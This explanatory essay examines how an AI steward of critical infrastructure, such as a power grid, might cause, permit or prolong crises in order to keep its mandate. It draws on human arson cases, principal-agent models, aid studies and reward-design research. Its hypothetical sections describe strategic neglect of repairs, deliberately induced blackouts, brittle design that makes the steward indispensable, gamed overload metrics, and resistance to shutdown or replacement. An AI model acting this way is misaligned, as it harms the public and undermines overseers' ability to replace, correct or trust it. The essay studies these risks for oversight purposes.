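# Arsonist-firefighter dynamics: AI stewards that create or prolong the crises they resolve

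## What is an arsonist-firefighter dynamic in AI stewardship?

In an arsonist-firefighter dynamic, a guardian's own acts, omissions or designs cause the crises that make the guardian seem necessary. The phrase comes from firefighters who set fires and then help put them out. In the AI version, the guardian is a steward, an AI system that people entrust with preventing and handling crises in some domain, such as a power grid. There is almost no direct evidence about AI stewards, so research on the pattern has to start from human precedents and invented examples.

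One of the best-documented precedents comes from Boston. In 1980 Massachusetts voters passed Proposition 2½, a cap on local property taxes, and by 1982 the Boston Fire Department had shrunk from 2,000 firefighters to 1,400. In 1982 and 1983, eight men, including police officers and firefighters, set between 163 and 260 fires in Boston and nearby towns. They had started with dumpsters in December 1981, but those fires drew little attention, so they moved on to buildings. They also removed 14 fire alarm boxes near their targets so that the fires would do more damage.

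Federal prosecutors alleged that the men meant to overstretch the city's emergency services to "dramatize the need to hire more police and firefighters" (indictment quoted in *Vigilant public helps put damper on arson*, The Christian Science Monitor, August 1984). Several of the men wanted such jobs. In a note to a television station, someone signing as "Mr. Flare" promised more fires until the city brought back all its idle police and fire equipment.

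The men's motives were probably more mixed than that. Gregory Bemis, whose fingerprint investigators found on the note, said in court that publicity was the main motive, but he also credited the fires with the passage of the Tregor Bill, a state law that paid for rehiring. Boston's fire commissioner, Leo Stapleton, did not believe the men were trying to get firefighters rehired at all. He said that none of the 257 men his department had laid off had set a fire, and that many of the fires came after the legislature had voted for the bill in June 1982. If the men set the fires to show that the city needed more firefighters, they had some other reason to continue after the vote.

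The U.S. Fire Administration's *Firefighter Arson* (2003) describes an FBI study of 25 cases, in which 75 firefighters were responsible for 182 fires. Excitement was the leading motive, especially among young recruits who wanted to use their training and look like heroes. The report lists setting fires to get work as one example under "profit". Prosecutors accused a part-time forest firefighter in Arizona of doing this in 2002, for a reported eight dollars an hour. Firefighter arson of either kind is rare. The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Report on the Firefighter Arson Problem* (2015) put arrests at over 100 a year, in a country with more than a million firefighters.

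The motive that the Boston prosecutors alleged, to prove a need for more staff or authority, is more plausible for an AI steward than the would-be hero's wish for applause. *What Sets Off an Arsonist* (Krzeszowski, 1993) classifies the would-be hero as a rational arsonist, meaning one who has a definable objective with a clear logical link to the fire. The motive alleged in Boston also fits that definition, and it requires only a goal that more staff or authority would serve and an audience that decides on staff and authority after looking at the fires. An AI system may have nothing like vanity, but it does have objectives, and a steward can pursue them only while it keeps its position. A system trained on human approval might also acquire something like the hero's wish for applause, but the argument does not depend on it.

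### A guardian with an end date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early and extreme proposal for an AI steward. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would protect humanity from its own technology while people worked out how to reach a good Singularity, the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world. Then it would step aside. In a follow-up paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), Goertzel allowed for two versions, one that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and one that prevents it permanently.

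The terms for the nanny's departure are odd. It must hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, within 200 years. If the hard problems are still unsolved by then, Goertzel suggests that humanity might launch it again for another couple of hundred years. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody discovers a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody can undo it.

The nanny is also instructed to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. A more intelligent AI would presumably count as such a technology until it became the rightful successor, so the nanny would in effect judge its own replacement. It would also have great influence over whether the hard problems were solved, which is the condition for the relaunch. As a safeguard, Goertzel gives the nanny a strong inhibition against actions whose results most humans would oppose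 if they knew of them in advance. That ought to rule out creating a crisis, but it is less clear whether it rules out letting one get worse.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning superhuman AI that reliably keeps goals good for humans. If they are right, building a nanny would not give people more time to solve those problems, because its builders would have to solve them first. Goertzel had already dismissed a stronger claim, that the nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, as "wholly implausible". A Friendly AI must keep its goals while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent, whereas the nanny has a built-in inhibition against rewriting itself quickly. This is a fair answer about self-modification, but it does little to solve the problem of stating the goals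 correctly, which Goertzel concedes is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument on this second problem. The arsonist-firefighter dynamic is part of it, because a crisis could still serve the goals of a nanny that never changed them.

More modest stewards would answer to people who can dismiss them. A steward's mandate is the authority and resources it holds, which humans can renew, narrow or end. A renewal is any occasion when they make that choice, such as when a contract expires, a parliament votes on a budget, or a minister orders a review after a disaster. A guardian that never faces renewal doesn't have to prove that it is still needed. In Boston, the mandate was the emergency services' payroll, and the vote on the Tregor Bill was a renewal.

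### Four routes to a blackout

Suppose a country hands its power grid to an AI steward. The steward decides which power stations run, keeps the voltage within limits, orders repairs and upgrades, and restores supply after a failure. Every five years the energy ministry decides whether to renew the steward's mandate.

The steward could do what the men in Boston did, but with a blackout instead of a fire. In the months before a review, it schedules too few of the power stations that hold the voltage steady. The grid collapses one afternoon, and the steward restores power by midnight.

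The steward could instead allow a blackout that others cause. For example, intruders might break into the control systems of several large power stations. The steward might detect them in time to isolate the stations but do nothing until the grid is down.

Strategic neglect is when a steward lets a foreseen and cheaply preventable problem grow because handling it later serves the steward better. This kind of crisis develops slowly and requires no adversary. For example, a steward managing a power grid sees the voltage in one region swing a little further every spring. New equipment would fix the problem for a small sum, but the steward keeps it off the repair list, and in the fourth spring the region loses power. Postponing the repair would have looked defensible on any single day in those years.

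Finally, the steward could build a grid that only it can run. It could replace settings that engineers can read with a control scheme that it adjusts every second, remove the manual switches, and keep the plan for restarting the grid inside its own software. This is brittle design, which means building or running a system so that it fails, or cannot be repaired, without its steward. Even if no blackout ever happens, officials who know that ending the steward's mandate would cause a crisis will be inclined to renew it.

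### Contribution, knowledge and purpose

When people ask whether an operator was to blame for a blackout, they combine three questions: whether it contributed to the crisis, whether it knew what was coming, and whether it acted as it did in order to stay necessary. The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which involved a human operator, shows how much the answers can differ.

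An expert panel set up by Europe's association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), concluded that many interacting factors combined to produce the collapse. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that the panel spread responsibility across the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, the power stations and the rules they worked under. Staff switched key voltage equipment by hand, which took time. Several conventional power stations delivered less than 75% of the reactive power (the part of the current that supports voltage) the operator had requested. Many renewable plants disconnected before the voltage reached the agreed limits. The grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 80 seconds. The panel could not establish the cause of some disconnections because data were missing, so the first question, about contribution, has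 only a partial answer.

Marina Serrano, who heads the association of Spain's large electricity companies, accuses Red Eléctrica of leaving a structural weakness in voltage control uncorrected after repeated alerts, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The panel did call ineffective voltage control the key phenomenon of the incident, in a passage quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. But Serrano is an interested party, since she speaks for companies that run power stations, and the panel faulted power stations too.

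Even Serrano accuses Red Eléctrica only of neglect, not of wanting a blackout or standing to gain from one.

The test of an AI steward's purpose is whether it would have done the same if the blackout had no bearing on its mandate. If the steward on the imaginary grid would have skipped the repair anyway, say because it ranks all slow faults too low, then it knowingly contributed to the blackout but was not protecting its position. The record of one blackout will seldom be enough to tell which explanation is right, since the same repair list fits both.

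The dynamic can exist without intent, because it requires only that the steward's conduct produce the crises that make it seem necessary. Suppose ten AI stewards each run a regional power grid, and none has any objective concerning contract renewal. A few happen to give slow faults low priority. Their regions have more blackouts, but also more quick recoveries that make the news. The ministry extends those stewards' contracts and drops some of the stewards in regions with few blackouts, because they appear to achieve little for their cost. After several rounds, most of the remaining stewards neglect slow faults, although none of them ever worked out that neglect makes renewal more likely.

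Brittleness can also grow without anyone planning it, so overseers who look only for bad motives would miss it. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on AI systems that only answer questions, lists people "simply becoming dependent" on such a system as a danger alongside traps and social engineering. Engineers who never restart a grid, for example, forget how to do it. Human institutions become brittle this way too. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator warned that the country's process for restoring power has never had a full test, as González (2026) reported in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

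### Indispensability and the counterfactual baseline

A steward's indispensability is the expected loss if humans withdraw it, minus the expected loss if it stays:

indispensability = E(loss if withdrawn) − E(loss if it stays)

Suppose the ministry expects blackouts over the next five years to cost 5 billion euros without the steward and 2 billion with it. The steward's indispensability is the difference, 3 billion. If it forecasts demand better and cuts the cost with it to 1 billion, its indispensability rises to 4 billion, and it has earned the increase. If it rebuilds the grid so that nobody else can run it, the cost without it might rise to 9 billion while the cost with it stays at 2 billion, raising its indispensability to 7 billion. If it trains human crews and writes clear manuals, the cost without it might fall to 3 billion and its indispensability to 1 billion, although the country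 is safer than before. High indispensability is therefore no sign of good work, because it measures how much people would lose by removing the steward.

A steward that causes blackouts raises the expected loss while it stays, so its true indispensability falls, perhaps below zero, but the ministry's estimate of its indispensability rises. Officials who blame the weather or a foreign intruder conclude that the grid is more dangerous than they had thought, and that they would have fared worse without such a capable steward. The same mistake protects a steward that permits a blackout or lets a fault get worse. These methods stop working once overseers trace the crisis to its source, whereas brittle design keeps working even when everybody understands it.

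To correct the misreading, overseers need a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of the crises that would have occurred under a different steward or none. Four blackouts in five years is a good record if there would otherwise have been seven, but a terrible one if there would have been only one. A national grid with no operator would soon collapse, so that comparison makes any steward look good. The previous human operator or a rival system is a harder standard. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, and the steward would hold much of the data needed to estimate it. Even in Boston, where one of the men confessed and named the others, counts of the fires they set differ by nearly a hundred.

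## Why might a steward gain from a crisis that lasts?

A steward has a reason to let a crisis last if solving it would leave the steward worse off than failing would. In *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, Powell (2019) models how this can happen between states. Studies of military aid, some of them older than the model, offer some evidence for it. Applying the idea to AI stewards means extrapolating from the model and the studies.

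Powell's main case is Pakistan. For years the United States pressed Pakistan to act against the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network, an allied militant group, both of which had havens in Pakistan. According to Ryan Crocker, a former American ambassador, Pakistanis believed that the Americans had walked away once and would do so again, so it would be mad to make an enemy of the Taliban and then face it alone. The history of American aid helps explain this fear. Aid rose from $141 million in 1979, just before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, to a peak of almost $1.3 billion in 1988, when Pakistan was the main channel for supplies to the Afghan resistance. The Soviet army left in 1989, and by 1992 economic aid had fallen below $35 million. After the attacks of September 2001, aid averaged more than $2.3 billion a year for the rest of the decade.

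### Paid until it succeeds

Powell's model is a game between a principal, who has a problem, and an agent, who can solve it more cheaply. On the imaginary power grid, the principal is the energy ministry, the agent is the AI steward, and the problem is a slow fault that keeps causing blackouts.

At the start of each period, the ministry either deals with the fault on its own, which ends the game, or pays the steward. The steward keeps the payment whatever it does next. It then chooses its effort, e, the probability that it fixes the fault in that period. If it succeeds, the game ends and the payments stop; otherwise, the ministry faces the same choice in the next period. The ministry cannot commit to paying after the repair, and the steward cannot commit to working once it has the payment. For an AI steward, "payment" could mean authority, computing power, or anything else that is useful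 for its goals and that the ministry can withhold.

The other quantities are:

- x, the payment in each period. It has a cap, because the principal cannot hand over more than it earns in a period.
- a, what success costs the agent in every period afterwards. For Pakistan this was a hostile Taliban next door. For a steward it might be the loss of its emergency powers.
- d, what the agent loses in every period after the principal takes over from it.
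- p and u, what the principal pays per period for handling the problem directly (p) and for living with it (u).
- β, the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. A patient agent has a β close to 1.

Effort itself costs the agent nothing, so laziness plays no part in what follows.

With no enforceable contract, the agent works only because the principal might end the arrangement. The harshest credible threat is that, if the agent slackens, the principal will stop paying and take over for good in the next period. The agent will go along with a demand for more effort until the danger of succeeding outweighs the benefit of keeping its place. One way to write that limit is:

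(1 − e) × β(x + d) = e × (a − βd) / (1 − β)

On the left is the chance that the problem survives, times today's value of still holding the position in the next period. That value is one more payment and one more period without the loss d, since the agent could always take the next payment, slacken and lose its place a period later. On the right is the chance of success, times the amount by which success leaves the agent worse off than losing its place would. Solving for e gives Powell's formula for the greatest effort that the principal can sustain:

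e = β(1 − β)(x + d) / [β(1 − β)(x + d) + a − βd]

The problem then lasts 1/e periods on average.

Powell gives no numerical example, so these values are invented for the grid: the payment is at its cap of 2, a = 1, d = 0.2, p = 2 and u = 3.

| Discount factor β | Greatest effort per period | Expected duration of the fault | Steward's total cost if it succeeds | Steward's total cost if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
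| 0.9 | 19% | 5 periods | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 38 periods | 100 | 20 |
| 0.999 | 0.27% | 365 periods | 1,000 | 200 |

If a period is a month, the most patient of these stewards leaves the fault in place for about thirty years. Patience makes things worse here because a steward that cares about the distant future counts what it will lose from success in every later period, while the ministry can still pay it at most 2 in any period. Once β is close to 1, the fault lasts for a little over a third of the steward's planning horizon, taken as 1/(1 − β) periods. These durations are the shortest the ministry can hope for, because the formula gives the greatest effort that any steady arrangement can support.

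The ministry renews the steward's mandate even though each period of the fault costs it 5, made up of 2 in payments and 3 in damage, and it could handle the fault itself for 2. In the model, direct handling costs 2 per period for ever, whereas a successful steward would end all the costs. At β = 0.99, the ministry can expect total costs of about 136 if it keeps the steward and 200 if it takes over. Powell proves that very patient principals always prefer to renew when payments have a cap.

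### When the ministry can see everything

Powell assumes that the principal sees exactly how much effort the agent makes and knows what the agent wants, yet the problem persists. A ministry in this position would know that its steward was giving the fault a 2.6% chance of repair each month, and why, but would still have no better option. Detection alone doesn't solve the problem, because a steward in Powell's model, unlike the Boston arsonists, doesn't need secrecy.

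If a is no greater than βd, the right-hand side of the first equation is zero or negative, and the steward loses nothing by making full effort. The ministry can therefore get full effort when the steward would lose no more by retiring after success than by being replaced, with the loss from replacement discounted by β because it comes one period later. Powell assumes that a is greater than d, so this case extends the model and is not one of Powell's own results.

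The gap between a and d therefore makes a problem last, and the end of the payments is not enough by itself. If people will switch the steward off whether it succeeds or is replaced, it may lose the same amount in either case, say 1 per period. Its greatest effort then gives it about a 75% chance of fixing the fault each period, and the fault lasts 1.3 periods on average, almost regardless of how patient the steward is. This result is more hopeful than the usual story about firefighters suggests.

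An AI steward would plausibly face such a gap. A ministry unhappy with its steward would probably replace it with a newer version from the same developer, with much the same goals and the same powers, so a steward that cared about those goals would lose little. If the steward succeeded, however, the ministry might close the whole program, and then no system would hold the powers. The gap would be smaller if the ministry planned to hand the grid to human engineers in either case.

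Monitoring matters more in a related model by Nicholson (2018), which Powell discusses. The principal sees only a noisy signal of how hard the agent is fighting an insurgency, so it has to pay extra to get effort it cannot observe. The agent receives this extra pay only until the insurgency is defeated, which gives it a reason to hold back. Better monitoring would reduce the extra pay and weaken that reason. An overseer would therefore want to know which problem it has, because closer inspection helps with Nicholson's but not Powell's.

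### Aid that ends with the enemy

Powell uses Pakistan to illustrate the model, but one country is not enough to test it. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, had already built a similar model and compared it with data. In Bapat's game, a donor decides on military aid, and the host government then negotiates with a terrorist group, defends itself or attacks. Aid helps the host fight, but it ends once the group is gone, so the host has little reason to destroy the group. Bapat suggests that donors keep paying because a host with aid is less likely to strike a deal with the terrorists, so the aid keeps them out of power even though it doesn't disarm them.

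Bapat tested this on terrorist groups between 1997 and 2006. *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard* (Kim, Li and Sandler, 2021) revisits the question and reports that Bapat found American military aid raised the survival of groups in the host country by 59%, and by 83% where the host's foreign policy was close to the United States'.

Kim and colleagues added Britain, France and Germany as donors and followed groups year by year, in some cases from 1990 to 2013. They counted a group as having failed if the army or police defeated it or if it splintered. They then estimated how long a typical group would last in a country with no aid from a given donor and in one with average aid. Aid lengthened the group's life by about 30% for Britain, 34% for France and the United States, and 128% for Germany. When they used the observed average life span as the starting point instead,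 the increases ranged from 62% for Germany to 110% for France. The individual percentages are not very reliable, because Germany has the largest effect under the first method and the smallest under the second, but all eight estimates show groups lasting longer with aid.

Kim and colleagues also measured the effect of aid from other countries by adding up, for each main donor, what the host received from everyone else. This other aid made terrorist groups more likely to collapse in the British, French and German cases, but had no significant effect in the American case. They argue that donors have different purposes, such as protecting investments or limiting the flow of refugees, so a host with many donors can destroy a terrorist group without losing all of its support. The other aid only partly offsets the effect of the main donor's aid. If all donors gave 10% more, the odds that a group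 collapsed would still fall by between 0.8% and 3.7%, depending on the main donor.

Aid might also go together with durable groups because donors send money to the places where terrorists are hardest to beat, even if no one is holding back. Lis reports in *Armed conflict, terrorism, and foreign aid* that aid flows respond to violence. In *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, Boutton describes work with David Carter in which the frequency and severity of anti-American terrorism strongly predicted American aid.

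Kim and colleagues tried to remove this effect by using the donor's total government spending as an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of aid but doesn't otherwise affect terrorist groups. This is ingenious, but it probably doesn't settle the matter. A donor's total spending in a given year is the same for every recipient, so it can only distinguish high-spending years from low-spending ones. American spending grew in the 2000s, while the United States was fighting long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and those wars could have kept groups alive even if no host government held back. The American sample also contains only 69 collapses in almost 5,000 group-years.

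The differences between recipients may be more informative than the averages. Boutton found that American security aid was associated with more anti-American terrorism when the recipient had a rival state or a personalist dictator (a ruler who depends on personal loyalty and has to keep buying it). Such regimes want the money for something other than fighting terrorists. American aid to Yemen under President Ali Abdullah Saleh shrank in 2005. After al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch tried to bomb airliners bound for the United States in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the plots "a blessing for us". Boutton interprets a series of odd prison escapes and amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders as partly a way to get aid. Indonesia also received American help after the Bali bombing of 2002, but its democratic government almost eliminated the threat of international terrorism from its territory.

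Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2020), in *Counterterrorism Policy*, model one reason why some governments do fight terrorists. Beating them can make a fragile regime more stable, which lowers the cost of success (*a* in Powell's model) and may even turn that cost into a gain. All of this fits Powell's model better than the cruder idea that anyone paid to fight a problem will keep it going. Whether a helper holds back seems to depend on how victory would affect it.

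### Neither loyal nor all-powerful

An obvious objection to applying this to AI is that an aligned steward, one that wants what people want from it, has no motive to let a crisis last, and a hostile superintelligence can take what it wants without needing a crisis as a pretext. On this view, the arsonist-firefighter dynamic is a problem for human institutions that AI will either cure or make irrelevant.

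Both halves of the objection hold for the stewards they describe, but many possible stewards fall in between. In a February 2025 essay on when an AI would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that much of the classic writing concentrates on an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. An AI like that has little to weigh up. A weaker AI's decision depends on how good its best permitted option is, how much it would gain by going rogue, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how likely it is to succeed.

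Strategic neglect meets these criteria fairly well. The gain is modest, but the steward doesn't have to do anything that looks like a revolt. A skipped repair, if discovered, looks like a poor maintenance decision. A steward with only a mild preference for keeping its mandate and strong inhibitions against violence or open disobedience might never attempt a coup but still leave the voltage equipment off the maintenance list.

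Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible", though far from obvious, that the first superintelligent AI could overpower everyone else if progress were fast enough. A steward with that much power would not need a crisis. The dynamic matters while a steward depends on human consent, because it then has to persuade people to keep it.

Some people hope that this dependence will keep AI systems well behaved. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that need humans to restore them after failures. Dependence can favor conduct that benefits people, but only if people direct their help to the systems that are really aligned, and the effect weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves. Directing help to aligned stewards is hard because, as with the ten regional grids, renewals can reward neglect that no steward intended.

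The other important case is a well-meaning steward that is convinced its successor would be worse. Suppose the slow fault costs the country 200 million euros a year. The steward expects the ministry to end its mandate once the fault is gone, and believes the next operator's mistakes would cost 500 million a year. By its own reckoning, leaving the fault alone saves the country 300 million a year. The steward can reach this conclusion without caring about its own survival. It only has to overestimate how much it is needed, which is an easy mistake to make.

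This steward doesn't seem aligned either, since an aligned one would repair the fault and then argue openly against its own dismissal. Alignment therefore has to include accepting a decision that the steward believes is harmful, and good intentions toward the public do not guarantee that.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to remove a steward's motive to keep itself in place. The paper proposes AI systems with no preference for their own continued existence, and imagines one whose goal is to preserve and expand human knowledge. With an ordinary drive for self-preservation, the system would exaggerate how indispensable it is and withhold information that would make it easier to replace. Without that drive, it would admit its limits and make way for a more capable successor. Yet it might still resist a shutdown it considered unjustified, reasoning that its goal required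 it to keep running. To deal with that remaining motive, the paper relies on a separate measure, a change in how training rewards the system from one episode to the next. This thought experiment cannot show how a real system would behave, but it distinguishes wanting to continue for its own sake from wanting to continue in order to serve a goal, two motives that people often confuse.

Developers also cannot be sure which kind of steward they have built. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic puts safety ahead of ethics, mainly because it worries that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail". A ministry choosing a steward would have at least as much reason to worry about the steward's values.

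A steward that neither fears dismissal nor distrusts its successor might still put off success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes agents that come to value the steps toward a goal as if they were the goal. In one example, a person wants an agent to shut itself down, and the agent earns a reward for each step toward shutdown. It may then stay on indefinitely to keep taking such steps. A grid steward that earned rewards for every measurable improvement in voltage control could likewise improve the region's voltage each year without ever fully fixing it.

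### How far the model fits an AI steward

Scholars disagree about how much the economics of principals and agents can teach us about AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats it, together with the law of agency, as a robust framework for the problems that AI agents create. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson are more doubtful in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*. They point out that economists have studied very different situations, that their models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and that the results may not hold if the models' assumptions change.

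Powell's result depends on the cap on payments. Without a cap, the greatest effort on the imaginary grid would approach 60% per period as both sides became more patient, and the fault would last for less than two periods. But at β = 0.999 the ministry would need to offer about 1,200 per period, and it can afford only 2. The cap is therefore realistic for money and for most kinds of authority, but less clearly so for everything an AI system might want, some of which could be easy to provide.

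The durations also depend heavily on β, and nobody knows what β would be for an AI steward. Researchers have tried to measure patience in language models by offering them a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered $1,000 now or a larger amount after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value drops quickly at first and then slowly, so the distant future keeps considerable weight. Larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports nearly the opposite: the choices of most models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not fit normal discounting. The main analysis in *Utility Engineering* left out models that gave inconsistent answers, which may explain part of the difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large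 Language Model* (2026) suggests that AI agents may need different discount functions from humans. If so, Powell's formula, which uses a constant β, might be the wrong one.

Answers about hypothetical money are weak evidence of how long a steward would wait in order to keep a mandate. The planning its job requires may be a better guide. A grid steward, for example, has to plan years ahead. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AI systems that plan over unlimited time, but notes that some tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, require a fairly long view. He adds that training could produce systems with unlimited horizons by accident.

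Powell gives both players the same β, and this assumption matters. A ministry whose minister thinks mainly about the next election might have a β of 0.9, while the steward has a β of 0.999. With the numbers above, the ministry would find the steward's effort far too low and would take over the grid itself. A very patient steward can therefore keep a problem going only if its principal is also patient or has no affordable alternative. The steward may be able to make the alternative unaffordable. If handling the fault directly cost the ministry more than living with it, the threat to take over would no longer be credible, and d would drop out of the formula. At β = 0.99, the expected duration would then rise from 38 periods to 52.

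Powell's model explains strategic neglect well but arson poorly, because in it a solved problem stays solved and the agent cannot start a new one. Real grids develop new faults all the time, which should reassure an honest steward that success won't put it out of work. But a steward that can also cause faults could fix each one promptly and still have more to fix.

In Powell's model, the principal cannot change how much the agent would lose by succeeding. The United States, for example, could not change what Pakistan feared from the Taliban. The overseers' main advantage is that an AI steward's developers have some influence over what it wants, and so over how much it would lose by succeeding, although they have no reliable way yet to check the result.

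## How can a steward bring on a crisis or let one ripen?

A steward that would gain from a crisis can bring one about through a long series of ordinary decisions, each of them defensible, or by leaving one small job undone. The evidence for both comes from electricity companies, voters, factories and simple simulations of AI agents. It is more useful for understanding how such crises arise than for estimating how often an AI would choose them.

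### Paid to relieve congestion

In most of Europe, electricity companies trade the bulk of their power the day before delivery, at a single price across a zone, often a whole country. This day-ahead market ignores the limits of the power lines inside the zone. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator has to correct it close to delivery through redispatch, which means paying plants beyond the bottleneck to produce more and getting plants behind it to produce less.

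Where power plants set their own prices for redispatch, they can play the "inc-dec" (increase-decrease) game. In an example with invented prices, a coal plant is in a windy region whose lines to the rest of the country are already full. The plant costs €70 per megawatt-hour to run and the day-ahead price is €60, so it should stay off. Instead it bids below cost and sells 100 megawatts for one hour at €60. The lines cannot carry the extra power, so the grid operator lets the plant buy back what it sold at €25, a low price that reflects the region's surplus of wind power. The plant makes €3,500 without generating anything. The operator must also buy 100 megawatts from beyond the bottleneck at €80, so it loses €5,500 on congestion that the plant added.

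Each step looks like normal trading. Even a small producer that cannot influence either price can profit from the difference between them, as Holmberg (2024) explains in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, solved a simple model of such a market and found that firms would play the game even under perfect competition, making congestion worse and earning windfall profits. Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, made the model more realistic by leaving firms unsure of their competitors' costs and of the network's limits. The gaming persisted, including in all seven variations they tried. CEER (2024), the council of Europe's energy regulators, also expects rational companies to exploit such opportunities eventually.

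Estimates of the damage vary widely. Holmberg cites a 2019 estimate by Hirth and others that gaming would increase the volume of redispatch in Germany by 300–700% if the country let plants name their prices instead of paying them based on estimated costs, as it does now. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, estimated in 2011 that inc-dec gaming alone had added £19–36 million to costs at the bottleneck between Scotland and England, while plants that used their market power where local competition was lacking had added £106–115 million.

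A rising redispatch bill doesn't prove gaming either. *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets* (Linnenbrink, 2026) reports that the cost in the zone Germany shares with Luxembourg rose from €1.3 billion in 2019 to €2.8 billion in 2024. Linnenbrink takes rising costs as a hint that gaming matters in practice, but Germany bases its redispatch payments on costs, so most of the increase probably has other causes.

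In the most notorious case, California liberalized its electricity market in the late 1990s with two price zones and paid companies to relieve congestion inside them. Enron and others played the inc-dec game. According to Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*, regulators had concluded by 1999 that the design was flawed, but gaming still contributed to the energy crisis of 2000–01, when the state suffered blackouts. In 2009, California introduced a separate price for each point on the grid.

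Gaming was only one cause of that crisis, but it could help cause a blackout by pushing the day-ahead schedule further from what the grid can carry. The operator then has more to correct at the last moment, when fewer options remain because some plants need hours to start.

The game also makes the underlying problem worse over time. Linnenbrink shows that the profits go to the producers that help the network least, such as those in regions that already have too much power. This gives companies a reason to build more plants there. The reverse may have happened in Italy, where the cost of such corrections fell from almost €1.5 billion in 2020 to €63 million in 2022, after the country improved its equipment and forecasts and redrew its zones. Holmberg thinks that less congestion also led to less gaming, which reduced congestion further, but so much changed at once that nobody can say how much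 this contributed.

An AI steward could do something similar without making any money from it. Suppose the energy ministry judges its steward partly by how many overloads it relieves, and the steward also writes the day-ahead schedule. The steward could plan with slightly optimistic figures for what each line can carry, then relieve the overloads that resulted. An engineer who checked any one figure would find it within the normal range. But the steward would be using up reserves on overloads it had caused, and might have too few left when a real fault occurred.

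Companies had to play this game against a grid operator that wanted to keep costs down. The steward would act as both company and operator, so it would be better placed to play it than Enron was.

Sometimes the crisis exists only in a forecast. Bloomberg examined British wind farms that the grid operator routinely tells to reduce their output, and reported that some of them overstate how much they will produce. They can then profit from withholding power they could not have generated. Bloomberg estimated that this costs consumers about £100 million a year, a figure Holmberg cites. A steward could likewise predict an overload that was never going to happen, take action, and claim credit for preventing it.

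Even a decision to switch off can bring on a crisis. Bloomberg also reported that some British power plants announce that they will shut down a few hours before the grid operator needs them. A plant may have to cool for hours before it can restart, so the operator pays a high price to keep it running until it is needed. It is normal for a power plant to shut down when demand is low, so only the timing is suspicious.

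### The vase on the conveyor belt

An AI agent may also undo its own rescue because of how its designers measure success. The classic example comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), in which a simple agent in a small grid world earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would break if it reached the end of the belt. In some tests, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on.

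The reward for the rescue doesn't explain this by itself. The researchers had added a penalty for side effects, which was supposed to stop the agent from disturbing its surroundings for no reason. At each step, the agent received

r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the difference between the actual world and a baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and in that world the vase was broken. An intact vase therefore counted as a disturbance. If the rescue earned 1 and the penalty was 0.1 per step (invented values), keeping the vase safe for 20 steps would leave the agent with a total of −1. It did better by collecting the reward and letting the vase break.

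This agent puts the vase back to erase the effects of having rescued it, not to rescue it again, so it is less like an arsonist than it appears. It does this because the penalty treats every departure from the baseline as bad, including the one the task was meant to produce. An overseer who instead uses a counterfactual baseline to estimate how much harm a steward prevented doesn't give the steward this incentive.

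A different reward removes the problem. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) suggest giving the agent a reward of 1 for every state in which the vase is intact or off the belt, and 0 otherwise. An agent that breaks the vase then loses all its later rewards. This reward would also stop a true arsonist, an agent that earned a reward for each rescue and put the vase back on the belt to earn another.

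But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent rewarded for every moment of safety has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down, since it goes on collecting reward after the task is complete. A reward large enough to keep the vase off the belt might also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. They considered the problem unsolved. A designer who rewards a steward for quiet, because rewarding rescues would make crises attractive to it, therefore gives it a reason to stay in the job.

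The 2018 paper had proposed another solution, which was to change the baseline so that each action is compared with doing nothing at that moment, taking account of foreseeable consequences. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to reverse it. But it may also have no reason to prevent harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door brings no reward.

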